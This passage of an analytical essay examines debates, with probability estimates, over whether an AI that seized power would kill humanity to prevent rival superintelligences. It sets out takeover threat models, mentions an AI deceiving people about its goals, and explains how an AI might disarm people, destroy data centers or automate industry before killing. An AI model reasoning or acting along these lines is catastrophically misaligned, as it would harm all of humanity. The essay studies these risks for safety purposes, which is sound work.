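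Soares did not dispute Christiano's estimates in his reply. He suspected that they disagreed instead about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage, and he did not expect a long fight over resources. But if an AI can become dominant quickly, it will soon be able to police people with few resources. Soares's expectation of a short conflict therefore weakens premise 3 as an explanation of why the AI would kill everyone.

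A commenter under Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI could easily leave humanity alive during a takeover only if it had become overwhelmingly powerful very fast, so people who expect slower progress should expect a deadlier takeover. This is a real problem for anyone who expects gradual progress, a gradual takeover and few deaths. Gradual progress leaves the AI vulnerable for longer, although it also gives people more time to notice the danger.

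### Why an AI might still prefer killing

The brain's efficiency also supports Soares's side of the argument, because it shows that a powerful mind does not need a large data center. If people discovered how to build a superintelligence that ran on a few hundred watts, one could fit in a closet, and controlling chip plants and power lines would no longer be enough to prevent rivals. The AI would have to watch people closely enough to notice when someone had an idea for such a machine, before they built it. States have never monitored anyone that thoroughly, so the history of weapons programs can't show that it is possible.

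Policing would also have no natural end, so even very small risks would accumulate. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 1 percent over 10,000 years and 63 percent over a million. This assumes, however, that a late rival would be as dangerous as an early one. An AI that had spread to thousands of star systems could lose Earth to a rival and still keep nearly everything. Another commenter under Soares's post doubted that humans alone could ever compete with an established superintelligence, which would be far better at building the next generation of AIs. On that view, human-built rivals matter only during the transition to superintelligence.

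States also have reasons to keep a defeated population alive that an AI might lack, because they want workers, taxpayers and trading partners. Greenblatt observed in the discussion of his notes that coups kill surprisingly few people and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those seizing power. He thought this would carry over to AI. Critics answered that coup leaders avoid killing because they want people to rule, and sometimes because they fear foreign sanctions. An AI with its own robots would have neither reason. The critics are right that this makes coups a doubtful guide, and the same objection applies to the occupations of Germany and Japan. But Greenblatt's comparison also recognizes that killing provokes resistance, which would matter to any AI that resistance could hurt.

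Keeping people alive may also be inconvenient for reasons unrelated to rivals. If the AI's factories would otherwise boil the oceans, it has to slow down or build shelters. Redwood Research's notes estimate that this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If so, the main burden of policing people would be keeping the planet, or at least some shelters, habitable, rather than guarding them.

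Sparing people would take very little from the AI, but if killing them carried no risk, a wholly indifferent AI would have reason to do it for any gain at all. Premise 3 may therefore be true of a dominant AI. But even a slight preference for people's survival would outweigh so small a gain, so the argument would then depend on premise 4. Christiano calls this the real crux of the issue and complains that Soares's post does not address it.

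Critics of Greenblatt have doubted that a slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough to save them. One objected that if saving Earth meant giving up a galaxy, the AI would lose about a hundred billion stars, even if that were a tiny share of its total. Someone who only slightly prefers apples to nothing won't buy any if peaches are always a better use of the money. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would actually give up the small share, just as most people would not kill a planet's inhabitants to gain another galaxy. He later estimated a chance of about 35 percent that AIs would care enough about people to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keep them alive. He acknowledges that this is a guess, and it can't be improved by studying nuclear history.

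### A weak AI in conflict with people

Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because it would find it harder to secure victory without killing people. An AI that had taken power but still felt somewhat threatened might also kill most people to keep that power. A slight concern for human survival would probably not prevent either kind of killing, because it could lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources but not to accept a several percent chance of losing everything.

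The commenter who linked slow progress to a deadlier takeover also said that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI, and that its later plans would be much simpler with people out of the way. Greenblatt answered that a mass killing would make events less predictable and could provoke a stronger response, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to wait. He noted that in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the killing at the end adds almost nothing to the AIs' chances of taking over, and would have hurt them at any earlier stage.

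He also asked how much each additional death would help. If an AI gains by killing 30 percent of people, it may not gain much more by killing 90 percent. This matters particularly for preventing rivals, because most people could not help build one. Once the leading engineers, their likely successors and the chip plants were gone, killing farmers and shopkeepers would add little protection. New experts might eventually come from among the survivors, but training them would take years.

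John Clark Levin, in notes posted on LessWrong in 2026, thinks that an outcome between few deaths and extinction is unlikely. People facing destruction would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin compares this to a country whose army can protect civilians until the army collapses, after which massacres may follow. Hospitals, power grids and supply chains would likewise keep working for a while and then fail all at once.

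Levin gives a 29 percent chance that a superintelligence either causes human extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, and an 8 percent chance of something in between. Many of the outcomes with few deaths involve no takeover, which is why his estimate looks much worse in the next table.

| Author | Estimate if an AI takes over |
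|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions of people die |
| Greenblatt | About 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin | About 89% of people die on average |

These figures cover deaths from every cause, including runaway industrial expansion, so they do not measure how often an AI would kill to prevent a rival. Greenblatt separately estimates deaths caused by taking and keeping power. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he expects this to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He adds that the toll could be a majority of humanity or almost nobody.

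The history of war gives some reason to doubt Levin's view that the choice is between defeat and extermination. Germany and Japan fought desperately until 1945, and the Allies ended the threat by disarming and occupying them. An AI that had beaten every army could also disarm the survivors, which would probably be easier than finding and killing them all. Levin's argument is more convincing about the fighting itself. If an AI could not be sure of winning, it might attack the power grids and factories that supplied its enemies, regardless of how many people needed them.

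He also questions whether the AI would weigh the downsides of its actions at all. He argues that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating or deliberately malicious persona, and that future AIs might fail in similar ways. Such an AI could kill everyone even if that was dangerous and unnecessary. That would be a reason to fear it, but it would be irrelevant to premise 3, which is about which method serves the AI's goals better.

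States in a weak position have sometimes made agreements, and a weak AI might try to do the same. People and the AI could share an interest in preventing more superintelligences, since a second one might be just as dangerous to people as the first. But people might also want a second AI as a defense against the first, and the AI could not easily trust their promise not to build it. People would have even less reason to trust an AI growing stronger each month. In 2018 the United States abandoned a nuclear agreement that Iran was keeping, which shows how easily such agreements can fail even between states.

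### The industry an AI depends on

A weak AI has another reason to keep people alive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge needed to make the chips is unwritten, and engineers learn it from other engineers on the job. The same kind of tacit knowledge makes weapon designers hard to replace.

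An AI that relied on working everything out for itself, without having practiced each step, would risk its survival on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would have to learn the work. Testing those skills in advance would give people a warning. AI Impacts suggests that people would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own chip factory than to tell whether it was lying about its goals.

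The AI could also persuade or force people to keep working until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the necessary workers are spread across the world and would all have to cooperate. This argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, but so does the argument that an AI would kill people to secure its future.

A reader of the post objected that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it does not seriously consider how an AI might get around them. The reader wrote that everyone agrees the AI would need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, suggested reasons the time might be short. One said that automating the economy is now the hard part of killing humanity, and another replied that people will happily help with it. The AI would also need to automate only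 what it used, such as computers, mining and transport, and could ignore food, films and medicine.

Companies already have strong reasons to automate power stations and chip plants, so an AI running a factory may soon stop looking suspicious. AI Impacts' argument is therefore strong against a sudden killing while society still depends on human workers, but it weakens as robots take over their jobs. It concerns when an AI could kill everyone without losing labor it needs, and does not show that an AI never would.

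This suggests that killing people to prevent a rival makes most sense during a limited period. Before that period, it would destroy the industry that keeps the AI running. During it, the AI might have enough machines to survive without people but still be at risk from their weapons or from a second superintelligence. Afterwards, the AI would be dominant and could stop rivals with almost no effort.

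Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether it would happen at all. An AI might become too strong for people to threaten before it stopped needing human workers, and then there would be no such period. Or it might gain its own mines, factories and power stations years before it could defend them against a determined attack. Soares expects an AI to act while people are still useful to it, to stop them from creating another AI. That would be its best choice only if protection from rivals were worth more to it than the human help it gave up, and if it were confident that its own industry could take over.

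An AI in the dangerous stage might be able to stop people from building a rival without killing everyone. It could destroy large data centers or take control of chip production while it built up its defenses. These measures might need to work for only a few years, and past attacks have delayed opponents that long when they hit something hard to replace. But people could still hit back at this stage, and by then they would know what they were fighting.

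### What suppression would do to people

A policy that stopped rivals without deliberately killing humanity could still be a catastrophe. One commenter under Soares's post suggested that a superintelligence would find it easier to destroy all human technology than to kill everyone. The commenter argued that human biology has changed little in 200,000 years, and that eight billion people without technology would not soon build another superintelligence. But most people depend on a global supply chain to survive, the commenter added, so for them losing technology might be just as bad as being killed outright.

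It might be worse than that comparison suggests, because the victims would starve over months. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, which is made in large chemical plants. An AI that destroyed all modern industry could therefore easily kill billions, and it would be misleading to call this a lesser means.

Removing only advanced chips would do far less harm. The world supported about 5.7 billion people in 1995 without AI chips. But today's hospitals, banks and power companies were not built to run without modern data centers, and a sudden loss would kill people before these institutions could adapt. In Iraq, the bombing of power stations and the sanctions that followed caused shortages of electricity and spare parts that harmed civilians long after the fighting stopped.

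Imposing control could also kill a great many people. If the world lost the same share of its population as Iraq did in the Iraq War, between about 30 million and 200 million people would die, depending on which estimate of Iraqi deaths is right. These figures only indicate scale, because a superintelligence might conquer the world with less violence than the United States and its enemies used in Iraq, or with far more. The higher figure is less than 3 percent of humanity but well above most estimates of all deaths in the Second World War.

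Survivors would live under a kind of inspection that no country has experienced. Inspectors in Iraq worked for a body that governments could argue with, and they were supposed to leave when they had finished. Guards against a rival superintelligence would have to stay forever. They would have to watch private conversations and forbid whole areas of science, and people could not vote them out or appeal to a higher authority.

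In the discussion under his post, Soares thought it unlikely that humanity would be confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". The commenter who had proposed AI police answered that neither restriction would be necessary, since an AI would give up little by avoiding both. People might then have good medicine, plenty of energy and perhaps even other planets, but only for as long as the AI chose to allow it.
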